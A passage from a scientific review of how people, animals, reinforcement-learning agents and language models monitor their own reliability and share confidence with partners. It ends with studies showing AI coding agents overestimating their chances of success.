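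Simulation theorists, by contrast, hold that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman, Paul Harris and others developed it. To predict how a colleague will solve a problem, I solve it myself and adjust for obvious differences between us, such as skill. I don't need general facts about what makes people act. In Goldman's version, self-knowledge comes first, because people notice their own mental states and then project them onto others. However, a person could use their own decision-making as a model without knowing much about how it works or how often it goes wrong.

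Another possibility, defended by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, is that the two abilities are separate. On this view, damage to one need not affect the other.

### Metacognition as a way of informing partners

In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) ask what conscious metacognition is for, given that so much self-monitoring happens without it. They distinguish two systems. System 1 metacognition works automatically inside one individual. For example, a group of neurons in the visual cortex may represent the length of a line by their average firing rate. The variation in their firing shows how far the neurons agree, and so how reliable the estimate is. If the brain uses this variation to weight the estimate, this is already metacognition, even if the person is unaware of it.

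Frith describes a study of skilled typists that shows how far such monitoring can differ from what people report. The experimenters secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors the typists had not made. The typists slowed down after their own errors, including the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones. Yet many of them accepted the blame for the inserted errors and were unaware of the corrected ones.

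System 1 is enough for one person, whose brain can learn from experience which of its own signals to trust. But my brain has no access to the reliability signals in yours. When two people work together, Shea and colleagues argue, system 2 metacognition closes this gap in several steps:

1. It selects a reliability signal from system 1, or infers one from several weaker cues, such as how long a decision took.
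2. It makes the signal available for report, for instance as "I'm fairly sure".
3. The partners work out what the report means for their decision. They may give one person's opinion less weight, try harder or start again.
4. What they conclude can change how each of them thinks later, because people teach one another what to do when they feel unsure.

System 2 is slow and depends on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, so it can pass on only a few signals, often a single summary. Shea and colleagues give the example of the signal-to-noise ratio in Bahrami and colleagues' model of confidence sharing.

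Theory of mind lets one person infer that another has seen a rabbit, whereas System 2 metacognition lets a person tell a partner that their own view of the rabbit is reliable. That information is about the speaker, although it benefits the partner. The two abilities could therefore be different and still both serve cooperation. Partners would need both, since a listener has to judge what a speaker means by "fairly sure".

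Shea and colleagues claim that people use system 2 metacognition to coordinate. More tentatively, they hypothesize that it evolved for this purpose and that people came to use it on their own only later, as a side effect. They expect other animals to have only system 1 metacognition, which they think can explain why some animals decline tests they are likely to fail. They also predict that preventing partners from talking about their reliability would harm performance on a new joint task in a way that preventing them from talking about the task itself would not. Their article is an opinion piece, and they call the evidence so far limited.

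Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, whose authors include four of the same researchers, argue that people learn explicit metacognition from one another. They divide it into three skills:

- Discrimination means telling metacognitive feelings apart from others. Someone who fears a bear should not mistake the fear for doubt about having seen one. A sports coach teaches this skill by telling a nervous athlete that they are excited, not unprepared.
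- Interpretation means learning what a feeling indicates. People usually take ease of reading as a sign that a statement is true. After experimenters show them false statements that are easy to read and true ones that are hard to read, they begin to do the reverse.
- Broadcasting means learning the words, gestures and tones of voice that convey confidence to others.

These experiments show that people can learn new meanings for their feelings, but they don't show where the original meanings came from. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that there is less evidence for their stronger claim, that useful forms of metacognition spread through a culture by a process like natural selection. If they are right, a group could improve its members' metacognition by teaching it, and the results might not depend on how well the members understand other people's minds.

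### Autism and divided attention

The accounts make different predictions about people who have difficulty with theory of mind and about people doing two tasks at once.

| Account | Self-judgement in people with weak theory of mind | Effect of a second task on confidence judgements |
|---|---|---|
| One ability for self and others | Also weak | Harm from tasks that use theory of mind |
| Self-knowledge first, in Goldman's version | Normal | Harm from tasks that use theory of mind |
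| Two separate abilities | Normal | No special harm from theory of mind |
| Metacognition for broadcasting | No clear prediction | Harm from any task that fills working memory |

Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2020) tested several of these predictions in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*. They first compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 others of similar age and IQ. Participants chose the lighter of two blue patches or the one with more dots. In one version, they then answered the question "Are you confident?" A "yes" won 30 points if their choice was right and lost 30 if it was wrong, while a "no" won or lost 10. The other version copied a gambling task used with monkeys. It had the same payoffs, but participants clicked on a triangle or a circle, and nobody mentioned confidence.

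The autistic group did as well as the comparison group at the visual task. On the confidence question, their metacognitive efficiency (the ratio meta-d′/d′) averaged 0.51, against 1.45 for the comparison group. The groups did not differ significantly in the gambling version. These results fit the view that people use the same ability to know themselves and to understand others, and suggest that people can gamble well without explicitly judging their own minds.

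The second experiment tried to create the same difficulty in 160 university students. Half of them also listened to short recorded phrases and chose the word that best described the speaker's state of mind, such as "disturbed" or "appalled". In a third experiment, two new groups of 31 only had to say whether the speaker was male or female. One group heard the original recordings, and the other heard sentences in a neutral voice with the words in reverse order, to prevent them from automatically inferring the speaker's state of mind.

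| Second task | Efficiency, confidence question | Efficiency, gambling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Naming the speaker's state of mind | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| Naming the speaker's sex, original recordings | 1.02 | Not tested |
| Naming the speaker's sex, reversed word order | 1.73 | Not tested |

Only the theory-of-mind task significantly reduced efficiency, and only on the confidence question. But the drop from 1.52 to 0.02 exaggerates the effect, because the ratio becomes unstable when d′ is small. Its standard deviation in the theory-of-mind group was almost 4. Meta-d′ fell less sharply, from 1.76 to 1.13. The comparison with the original recordings also gave weak evidence. Its Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, was 1.4, and Nicholson and colleagues treat only values above 3 as firm evidence. They acknowledge that choosing between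 new emotion words on every trial may simply take more attention than repeatedly choosing between "male" and "female".

This last doubt affects the other accounts too. Heyes and colleagues treat sensitivity to mental load as a hallmark of explicit metacognition, yet the tasks about the speaker's sex had no significant effect on it. *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* also reports that a memory load had no effect on metacognitive efficiency, although efficiency was fairly low throughout. If only theory of mind interferes with metacognition, the result supports Carruthers and counts against the idea that any mental load should impair it, but the result no longer supports him if the emotion task was just harder. An experiment with second tasks of equal difficulty could distinguish these explanations.

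Other studies of autism have produced mixed results. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019) had participants bet on their own decisions. In samples of students and the general population, people with more autistic traits bet less accurately. Adults diagnosed with autism were as accurate as a comparison group but took longer. They may have reached the same judgements by a slower route, or the bets may have required no explicit metacognition, as in the gambling task. *Beyond Theory of Mind* describes a study by Amodeo and colleagues of 30 autistic adolescents and 26 others. The autistic group was worse at interpreting animated characters but no worse at predicting what they themselves would remember, as one would expect if the two abilities were separate. *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*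 notes that some studies have found better metacognition in autistic people.

The evidence from child development is inconclusive. Children begin to rate their own performance at four or five, around the age they begin to pass theory-of-mind tests, according to *The future of metacognition research*. But Heyes and colleagues cite a study in which three-year-olds could already distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent when they could express their confidence using pictures. The similar ages may partly reflect when children become able to talk about minds.

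### Judging a partner without speech

If self-knowledge is interpretation, people may be no better at judging their own answers than a well-placed observer. Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, tested this with 48 women in pairs. One woman decided which of two tones was higher and rated her confidence from 1 to 4. Her partner watched in silence, saw her answer but not her rating, and guessed how confident she was. In one condition the partner also heard the tones, and in another she wore soundproof headphones. Each woman later watched a silent video of herself and guessed her own earlier confidence. The researchers calculated how well each set of ratings separated right answers from wrong ones.

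| Whose answer the participant judged | Tones audible | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Her own, while doing the task | Yes | 0.60 |
| Her partner's, while watching | Yes | 0.59 |
| Her partner's, while watching | No | 0.53 |
| Her own, on video | No | 0.53 |

The women judged their partner's answers as well as their own when they could hear the tones, and when they could not, knowing themselves gave them no advantage. Carruthers's account would predict this, but other explanations also fit. An observer who heard the tones could decide for herself which was higher, then lower her rating if her partner disagreed. She might be using her own hearing as a model of her partner's, as simulation theorists propose, or just checking the answer. The women were also only slightly better than chance at judging their own answers, so an observer could not have done much worse.

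Observers also used behaviour. When observers could not hear the tones, the partner's response time accounted for 49% of the relationship between her confidence and their guesses. When women watched themselves on video, response time accounted for only 29%, so they must have relied more on other cues, though these did not make them more accurate.

In *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty* (Jiang, Wang and Wan, 2022), 28 people in a brain scanner judged the direction of moving dots and rated their uncertainty. They also judged another person's decisions and their own past ones. For these, the display made the difficulty obvious without making them unsure themselves, so they could not use their own uncertainty as a guide. They separated right from wrong decisions about equally well in all three cases. However, activity in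 one part of the frontal lobe tracked their current uncertainty, while activity in another part tracked the uncertainty they attributed to others. They also weighed the available cues in the same way for their past selves as for other people. So the important distinction may be between what people are experiencing now and what they have to reconstruct, including their own past.

Brain stimulation studies provide less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, stimulated a region that earlier research had linked to both abilities. This lowered the 35 participants' general confidence in their visual judgements, but did not change how well they knew when they were right (their metacognitive efficiency) or how well they worked out where a character falsely believed a ball to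 be. *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* likewise reports that stimulating a nearby region had no significant effect on theory of mind, and that the brain networks for metacognition and theory of mind overlap only weakly. It adds that weak overlap alone cannot refute Carruthers, who expects the brain to receive different information about oneself and others.

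Judging a partner also requires knowing the partner's ability, which one's own confidence cannot reveal. Bang, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others*, asked people to bet on their own decisions and on those of three players who differed in skill. When betting on another player, participants combined estimates of the player's ability and the decision's difficulty. They could estimate difficulty from their own experience, but they had to learn each player's ability separately. People therefore seem to use some of the same cues and concepts for themselves and others, without the two kinds of judgement being the same.

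### Using one's own policy to model another agent

Simulation theory has a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Raileanu and colleagues had pairs of agents play games in which each had a hidden goal and the rewards depended on both goals. Each agent used its own policy to work out what the other wanted, in four steps:

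1. It puts itself in the other's position by giving its own policy the other's situation and a guess at the other's goal.
2. The policy predicts what the other will do.
3. The agent sees what the other actually does and adjusts the guess to make that action more probable. The policy itself stays the same in this step.
4. It uses the new guess to choose its own next action.

The agents learned to play better with these guesses, both when they had to cooperate and when they competed. Raileanu and colleagues adjusted the guess by small steps, but Bayes' rule shows the logic more simply. If $\pi(a \mid o, g)$ is the probability that the agent itself would take action $a$ in situation $o$ with goal $g$, then after seeing the other take action $a$,

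$$P(g \mid a, o) \propto P(g)\,\pi(a \mid o, g).$$

Suppose the other agent wants red coins or blue coins, with equal probability at first. The observing agent would itself step towards the red coins 80% of the time if it wanted red and 20% of the time if it wanted blue. If the other agent takes one step towards red, the probability that it wants red rises to 80%. After two such steps it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

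This works only if the other agent would act as the observer would. Suppose the other agent is a wheeled robot that wants blue coins but has to go round a staircase, past the red ones. It would step towards red 80% of the time whichever colour it wanted, so its goal can't be inferred from its steps. An observer that can climb stairs would be 94% sure of the wrong goal after two steps and 99.9% sure after five. Further observation makes the error worse because the observer interprets every step as if the robot could climb stairs too. To correct the mistake, the observer needs to learn how the robot differs from it. Simulation theorists allow for such adjustments, but the observer can't derive them from its own policy.

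An agent of this kind also shows that two abilities can use the same mechanism without being the same ability. It uses one policy both to act and to interpret others, but the method gives it no information about how often its own actions succeed. Better models of its partners would not, by themselves, enable it to learn when to ask for help.

### Can language models look inward?

Researchers can test for privileged self-knowledge more directly in language models than in people, because they can give an outside observer a complete record of a model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to knowledge that comes from a system's internal states and that outside observers can't obtain, a definition Liu and colleagues adopt. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether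 they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples of its actual behaviour.

The first model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even when the second was more capable in general. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

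The result does not require a model to monitor its own thinking. A model could predict its answer by partly working it out, and a different model would do this less accurately because it works differently. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues addressed this possibility by comparing models with near-identical counterparts. They asked 21 open models questions about grammar and likely next words, then checked whether the answers matched the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's answers would be expected to.

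Other experiments examine activity inside the network. In work that Liu and colleagues review, Li and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. They gave models examples labelled with scores for the models' own internal activity. The models could often report this activity better than chance and could sometimes change it, but only for a small part of their total internal activity. Models may be able to do some of this without introspection, since the wording of an example can reveal what activity it will produce.

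Researchers can avoid that problem by inserting the activity pattern for a concept directly into a model and asking whether it notices anything, since the text then contains no clue to the concept. Liu and colleagues report that models can detect and identify such concepts in some settings, but that the ability is fragile. This is better evidence of access to internal states than correct self-prediction, but it involves artificial changes and does not show whether a model knows when it is about to make a mistake.

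Models have also become better at explaining their decisions. Liu and colleagues report that Cash and Oppenheimer found GPT-5 could describe how much weight it gave to different factors about as well as people can, while the older GPT-4o could not. But people aren't very good at this, as the jam experiment shows, and a model might infer the weights from general knowledge about such decisions.

Cooperation depends most on whether information about reliability reaches the partner. Liu and colleagues describe methods that detect signs of a coming error in a model's internal activity, and one that uses such signals to improve decisions about when to use a tool. In the latter method, an external program reads the signal, so the model does not make the judgement itself. They also report that leading models mostly fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully. For example, a model might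 give conflicting answers to the same question on different attempts and state each one confidently.

This resembles a system 1 signal that system 2 fails to broadcast, although the resemblance doesn't show that language models have two systems like those Shea and colleagues describe. The failure is at least partly correctable, since models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully when their instructions described them as having good metacognition, and when training rewarded them for judging their own performance accurately. Without such improvements, a partner would have to read the signal from the model's internal activity, which requires access to the network.

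## Do other animals know their limits, and do they use this to cooperate?

Shea and colleagues expect other animals to monitor their own reliability but not to share this information with a partner. Self-monitoring is hard to test because animals cannot say how sure they are, so researchers let an animal either take a test or decline it for a smaller, guaranteed reward. An animal that can tell when it will probably fail should decline those tests and take the rest.

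### Monkeys that decline a memory test

In 2001, Robert Hampton of the US National Institute of Mental Health published an experiment of this kind with two rhesus monkeys. Each trial had four steps:

1. The monkey saw an image on a screen.
2. The image disappeared for a while.
3. The monkey chose between taking a memory test and declining it. On some trials the test was the only option.
4. If the monkey took the test, it saw four images and had to touch the one from step 1.

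The monkey earned its favourite reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, as Persaud explains in Times Higher Education. It earned a small reward whenever it declined.

A made-up example shows why the trials without a choice are important. Suppose a monkey remembers the image on 60% of trials and always gets those right. On the other 40% it guesses, and is right a quarter of the time. If it has to take every test, its accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. If it can decline tests, its accuracy on those it takes rises to 100% when it declines whenever it has forgotten, but stays at 70% when it declines at random. Higher accuracy on chosen tests than on compulsory ones therefore suggests that the choice depended on the state of the monkey's memory.

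Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, an article about a similar test of an Arctic fox, adds that the monkeys' memory got worse with longer delays and that they declined tests after long delays. When they could decline, they remained accurate even after these delays. They had to decide before the four images appeared, so they can't have declined just because none of the four stood out.

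Monkeys can also judge an answer they have already given. In an experiment described in the fox article, Kornell, Son and Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, then nine that included one of the six. The monkeys had to touch the repeated picture and then choose one of two icons. Choosing the high-confidence icon earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while choosing the low-confidence icon always earned a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones, much like the people who bet on their own visual decisions.

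### Apes that check and bees that leave

An animal that lacks information can also look for it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews experiments in which a researcher puts food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while an ape watches and sometimes behind a barrier. The ape can choose only one tube, but it may first bend down and look through them. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look more often when they have not seen where the food went.

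Two results suggest that the apes' searching depends on what they already know, and that they don't just search until they see food. When looking takes more effort, apes make far fewer unnecessary checks but still look when they need to. Apes that can locate food by sound also look less often if the researcher shakes the tube so that the food rattles.

Their checking is still imperfect. After seeing that all the other tubes are empty, apes rarely conclude that the food must be in the last one. They also sometimes look even when they have watched the researcher hide the food, and do so more often when the food is especially attractive. They may be double-checking because they have more to lose, but Subias and colleagues note that apes may simply enjoy looking at food.

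Honeybees also avoid difficult decisions. Clint Perry and Andrew Barron gave free-flying bees a visual task that rewarded right choices and punished wrong ones, and let them leave without choosing. Their early report, *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (2012), found that some bees left more often as the task became harder and did better on trials when they could leave. These bees also took longer to leave on harder trials, and they used the option in a newly learned task. The full study followed in 2013.

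### Uncertainty or learned association?

Le Pelley and other critics argue that an animal could learn to decline difficult tests from rewards alone, without any estimate of its own uncertainty. Suppose it learns a separate value $V$ for answering each stimulus, and adjusts this value after every reward or penalty $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Over many trials, $V$ settles near the average result of answering that stimulus. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 1 and declining is worth 0.2, the animal ends up with these values:

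| Stimulus | Accuracy | Value of answering | Value of declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.9 | 0.2 | Answer |
| Medium | 70% | 0.4 | 0.2 | Answer |
| Hard | 55% | 0.1 | 0.2 | Decline |

An animal can appear to know its limits when it has learned only that answering a hard stimulus earns little reward. If it always picks the option with the higher value, it will decline only that stimulus.

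In a memory test, a monkey could use the length of the delay as a cue for when to decline, just as it could use the stimulus in other tests. However, a monkey that used only the delay would decline equally often whether or not it remembered the image, so after a given delay it would be equally accurate on chosen and compulsory tests. After long delays, Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on compulsory ones, which is hard to explain this way.

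The critics can reply that the animal associates rewards with something internal, such as a weak memory. Shea and colleagues accept that simple reward learning could produce the automatic kind of metacognition, which they call system 1. They think that even in the best experiments, an internal signal of high confidence might directly trigger the choice to seek a reward. But an animal that uses the strength of its own memory to decide whether to take a test is already monitoring and controlling its thinking. The disagreement is then partly about what more an animal must do to count as having metacognition.

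Transfer experiments test whether an animal has learned more than which stimuli to avoid. If it had learned only that, it would have to learn again when to decline tests with new stimuli. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown found that monkeys carried over their use of the decline option from perceptual tests to memory tests. In the last experiment, the monkeys had to decide whether to decline before the test appeared, so they had few visible cues to its difficulty. Brown calls the evidence for a general internal cue, such as uncertainty, provisional.

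Other researchers delayed all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, which made it harder for animals to connect each response with its result. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the behaviour of nonhuman primates, and that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their thinking. The evidence for capuchin monkeys is unclear. For bees, Perry argues in The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them* that it's unclear whether learning by association or computing uncertainty is the simpler explanation. A bee learning by association would still have to tell difficult trials from easy ones, and computing uncertainty might be just as easy for its brain.

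Brain recordings support the idea that animals use internal signals. Shea and colleagues cite experiments in which animals' choices followed the activity of neurons in the frontal cortex more closely than they followed the stimuli. Subias and colleagues describe monkeys with impaired function in a different part of the frontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. These monkeys' judgements about their memory or perception did not match how well they actually remembered or perceived, and they behaved as if they did not know things that they did know. We would not expect this if the monkeys relied only on a stored value for each stimulus, but the impairment could also have disrupted how they learned or used the option to decline.

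Monkeys also make errors of confidence that resemble people's. Indirect cues, such as how similar the test images are to one another, can lead them to over- or underestimate their performance. Subias and colleagues point out that people may rely on external cues too, so an animal that uses them doesn't necessarily lack metacognition.

Another objection, from Carruthers, is that an animal may decline a test because it seems risky or makes the animal anxious, and look into a tube because it is curious, without knowing that it is uncertain. This would matter for communication, because an animal that only reacts to its anxiety may have nothing it can deliberately report. To test whether an animal can do more than this, Shea and colleagues propose training it to bet on decisions that are probably right, then rewarding it only for bets on decisions that are probably wrong. An animal that learned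 the new rule could treat its own uncertainty as information and give it a new meaning, which they think requires system 2.

### Telling a partner what it does not know

A second group of experiments tests whether animals act on what a partner knows. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, studied three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. A bonobo sat opposite a researcher at a table with three cups and watched a second researcher hide food under one of them. The bonobo got the food only if the researcher opposite found it.

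The bonobos first learned that this partner always revealed the food when he had seen where it was. In the test, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the second researcher hid the food. The barrier had a window on 24 trials per bonobo and was solid on another 24. On both kinds of trial, after the second researcher removed the barrier, the partner looked over the cups twice and asked where the food was, then waited until 10 seconds had passed, even if the bonobo pointed.

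The bonobos pointed more often and sooner when the partner had not seen the food. Their odds of pointing when he had seen it were 0.29 times their odds when he had not (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). For example, a bonobo that pointed on 75% of trials with an ignorant partner would point on about 47% with a knowledgeable one. They pointed to the right cup more often than chance. Nyota also pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, so he was not just reaching for the food. The sample was only three bonobos, and Michigan Public (2025) quotes Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, as saying that at least two of them showed the effect.

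*Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) argues that the bonobos could have learned this pattern from rewards. The trials with a window were almost identical to the practice trials, in which the bonobos got food without pointing. Behind the solid barrier, a partner would find the food only a third of the time without help. The bonobos may also have learned from years with people that pointing usually helps, and then learned to stop in the trials with a window. Townrow and Krupenye found no evidence of learning during the test. This counts against the idea that the bonobos learned the difference between the two barriers from rewards, but it counts less against the idea that they arrived with a habit of pointing. Tauzin also cites a larger study with an unfamiliar task, in which human infants adapted their pointing to what a partner knew and apes did not.

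Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos set out to influence the partner but doubt that they represented his ignorance. They compare the bonobos to a chained prisoner who sees a stranger walk past, bangs on the window and points at the key lying outside, without any idea of what the stranger knows. Similarly, a bonobo might have no expectation about a partner who had not seen the food, and point just in case.

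To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test what apes expect an ignorant partner to do. An ape that understands ignorance should expect the partner to search for information. It should also be surprised if the partner finds food under one of 50 cups on the first try. In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) defend their interpretation as a better fit with other studies of apes, but concede that their experiment can't rule out this alternative.

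For simple coordination, the alternative would often be good enough. A partner who follows the rule "point unless the other has seen the food" helps when needed. The rule is less useful when sending a message takes a lot of time or effort, or when the other has a false belief, because the partner then needs to predict what the other will do without help.

### Chimpanzees that warn one another

Field experiments test whether apes also inform each other without training. In one, researchers put model vipers in the paths of 33 wild chimpanzees in Uganda. *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger* (Crockford, Wittig and colleagues, 2012) reported that the chimpanzees called more in response to the snake when other group members were unaware of it. According to USA Today's *Chimps warn their unaware friends of dangers*, they were about twice as likely to repeatedly warn group members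 who did not know about the snake as those who had heard earlier calls. They almost never called to those who had seen it themselves.

*Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes* (Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler, 2017) also examined what the chimpanzees in this experiment did besides calling. In 14 of 37 trials, a chimpanzee moved to where it could see both the snake and an approaching group member, and looked back and forth between them. This behaviour, which the researchers call marking, lasted an average of 55 seconds before the group member saw the snake and 15 seconds afterwards. It always continued until the group member had seen the snake, and it ended as the group member left and was out of danger in only two trials.

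The warnings seem to have worked. When a chimpanzee called or marked, the others never passed within a metre of the snake, which is close enough for a bite. When it gave no signal, they came that close in 6 of 15 trials.

A chimpanzee might have been reacting to how its companions behaved rather than to what they knew. To rule this out, Crockford and colleagues replaced the companion with a hidden loudspeaker. Ten chimpanzees heard either a call that chimpanzees make at rest or an alarm call, and a few seconds later came across a model snake. At that point, the call was their only cue from the companion. The resting call suggested that the companion had not noticed the snake, and the chimpanzees called and marked more after it than after the alarm call.

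The chimpanzees called faster after hearing the alarm call, whereas they should have called more slowly if it had made the snake less of a surprise. A simpler rule, like the one Royka and Santos suggest for the bonobos, is harder to exclude. A chimpanzee could call unless it has evidence that its companion knows about the snake, which wouldn't require it to represent the companion as ignorant.

### Recruiting and coordinating with partners

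Apes may also need to know when a task requires help and who can provide it. Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello tested this in *Chimpanzees recruit the best collaborators* (2006). A chimpanzee could bring in a tray of food by pulling both ends of a rope at once, and could unlock a door to let in a partner. The chimpanzees unlocked the door more often when the ends were too far apart for one animal to pull alone. In a second experiment, they worked with two partners, one much better at the task, and afterwards chose the better one more often.

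This is close to delegation, because the chimpanzee had to recognise what it couldn't do and use what it had learned about its partners. But it could see that the rope ends were too far apart, so unlike Hampton's monkeys, it didn't have to judge whether its memory or perception was reliable.

Shona Duguid and colleagues (2014) compared chimpanzees with young children in a Stag Hunt, where the hare was a modest reward and the stag a better one. When the modest reward was worth little and partners could easily see each other, pairs of both species got the better reward more than 90% of the time. When the researchers raised the risk and made the partner harder to observe, the chimpanzees succeeded less often, while the children communicated more often and more specifically and continued to succeed. Sharing intentions would have helped the chimpanzees, but the study does not show whether they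 were unable to do so or saw no reason to.

Chimpanzees can make their actions more informative in other cooperative tasks. Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues (2017), in *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions*, found that chimpanzees and bonobos adjusted how visible their choices were depending on whether they were cooperating or competing with a partner. They did particularly well when cooperating. The researchers contrast this with apes' poor performance in earlier experiments, many of which required the ape to understand that someone was giving it information to help it. An ape might therefore fail such tests because it does not expect a partner to be helpful.

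Animals may also fail to cooperate because they lack motivation. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* explains that chimpanzees rarely help a partner unless the partner signals a need, for instance by reaching for an object. Researchers disagree about whether this signal works by making the partner's goal clearer, drawing attention to the task or putting pressure on the helper. Competition over food also matters. In *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, bonobos were better than chimpanzees at continuing to cooperate when one animal could take all the food, but the two species did about equally well when the food was easy to share.

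### Could an animal tell a partner that it is unsure?

The opt-out tests measure what an animal knows about itself, and the pointing and snake experiments measure what it tells others about the world. None of them tests whether an animal tells a partner how reliable its own information is. For example, a chimpanzee that reaches for an object communicates that it needs something, but not that it may be wrong.

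An experiment by Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues comes closer because it connects an animal's confidence with a partner's opinion. As Subias and colleagues describe it, chimpanzees and children chose between two boxes, one of which held a larger reward. The researchers then turned the boxes to show the contents through lenses that changed their apparent size. When the new view contradicted their choice, chimpanzees and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before deciding, while three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, a partner picked the other option. Even the three-year-olds then checked again, but O'Madagain and colleagues found that the apes ignored the disagreement. The apes could therefore doubt their own judgement, but they did not treat a partner's judgement as a reason to do so.

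This experiment also concerns how an animal receives an opinion. To test whether apes send information about their confidence, researchers could adapt the bonobo experiment by giving the bonobo sometimes a clear view of the food and sometimes a brief or blurred one, and giving its partner an imperfect view of his own. Evidence that the bonobo communicates its confidence would require it to signal more strongly when it is more likely to be right, and the partner to make better choices by using the strength of its signal.

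Such a result would need controls. An unsure bonobo may hesitate, and a partner can learn from the hesitation even if the bonobo isn't communicating anything. In the experiment by Vuillaume and colleagues, women used their partners' response times in this way. If the difference between strong and weak signals appeared only when a partner was present, hesitation alone could not explain it. The bonobo should also vary its signal with its own reliability when the partner's knowledge stays the same, since otherwise it might only be responding to what the partner has seen.

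A positive result would contradict the view that only humans share confidence with their partners. Shea and colleagues could still argue that language lets people share more kinds of information about their thinking and discuss what it means. Their reversed betting test would help show whether the apes had anything like this flexibility.

A negative result would fit their view but not establish it, because apes may fail when they have no motive to inform a partner or do not understand the task. The result would be more convincing if the same apes declined tests they were likely to fail and pointed to help a partner who lacked information, yet never let a cooperative partner know when they were unsure. They would then have shown both of the abilities that sharing confidence seems to require, but not combined them.

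## How well do AI agents know what they can do?

A monkey can reveal its confidence only through its choices, but an AI agent can also state its confidence as a percentage before, during and after a task. An agent that foresees failure can delegate the task before spending any effort on it. One that notices midway that its approach isn't working can stop or ask for help, and one that doubts its finished work can send it to a reviewer. For many of the agents that researchers tested in 2025 and early 2026, the later judgements were no better than the earlier ones, even though an agent learns more about a task by working on it.

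### Before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The researchers told the models not to solve the task yet and warned them that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences. Then, in a separate request, they had the model write the program and checked whether it worked. They switched off hidden reasoning in models that normally use it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate.

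Every model overestimated its success rate, and more capable models were not reliably better at predicting their own success. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell and AUROC rose with general ability, though most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models. The GPT and Llama families showed no trend. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for the same tasks, but they cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which language models discriminated about as well as people, or better.

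Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder software tasks, which on average required changes to 107 lines of code in four files. For each model, one agent attempted the task and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the existing code but not run or change it. The table shows the mean estimates at each stage, in per cent.

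| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the attempt made it almost impossible to tell hard tasks from easy ones, so a partner would have learned almost nothing by asking it which tasks to take over.

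### Choosing which jobs to accept

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their estimates by offering them contracts for programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract earned one dollar if its program worked and lost one dollar if it didn't, while declining cost nothing. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and could look back at its earlier decisions and results. They also told the models in the instructions that failing at an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

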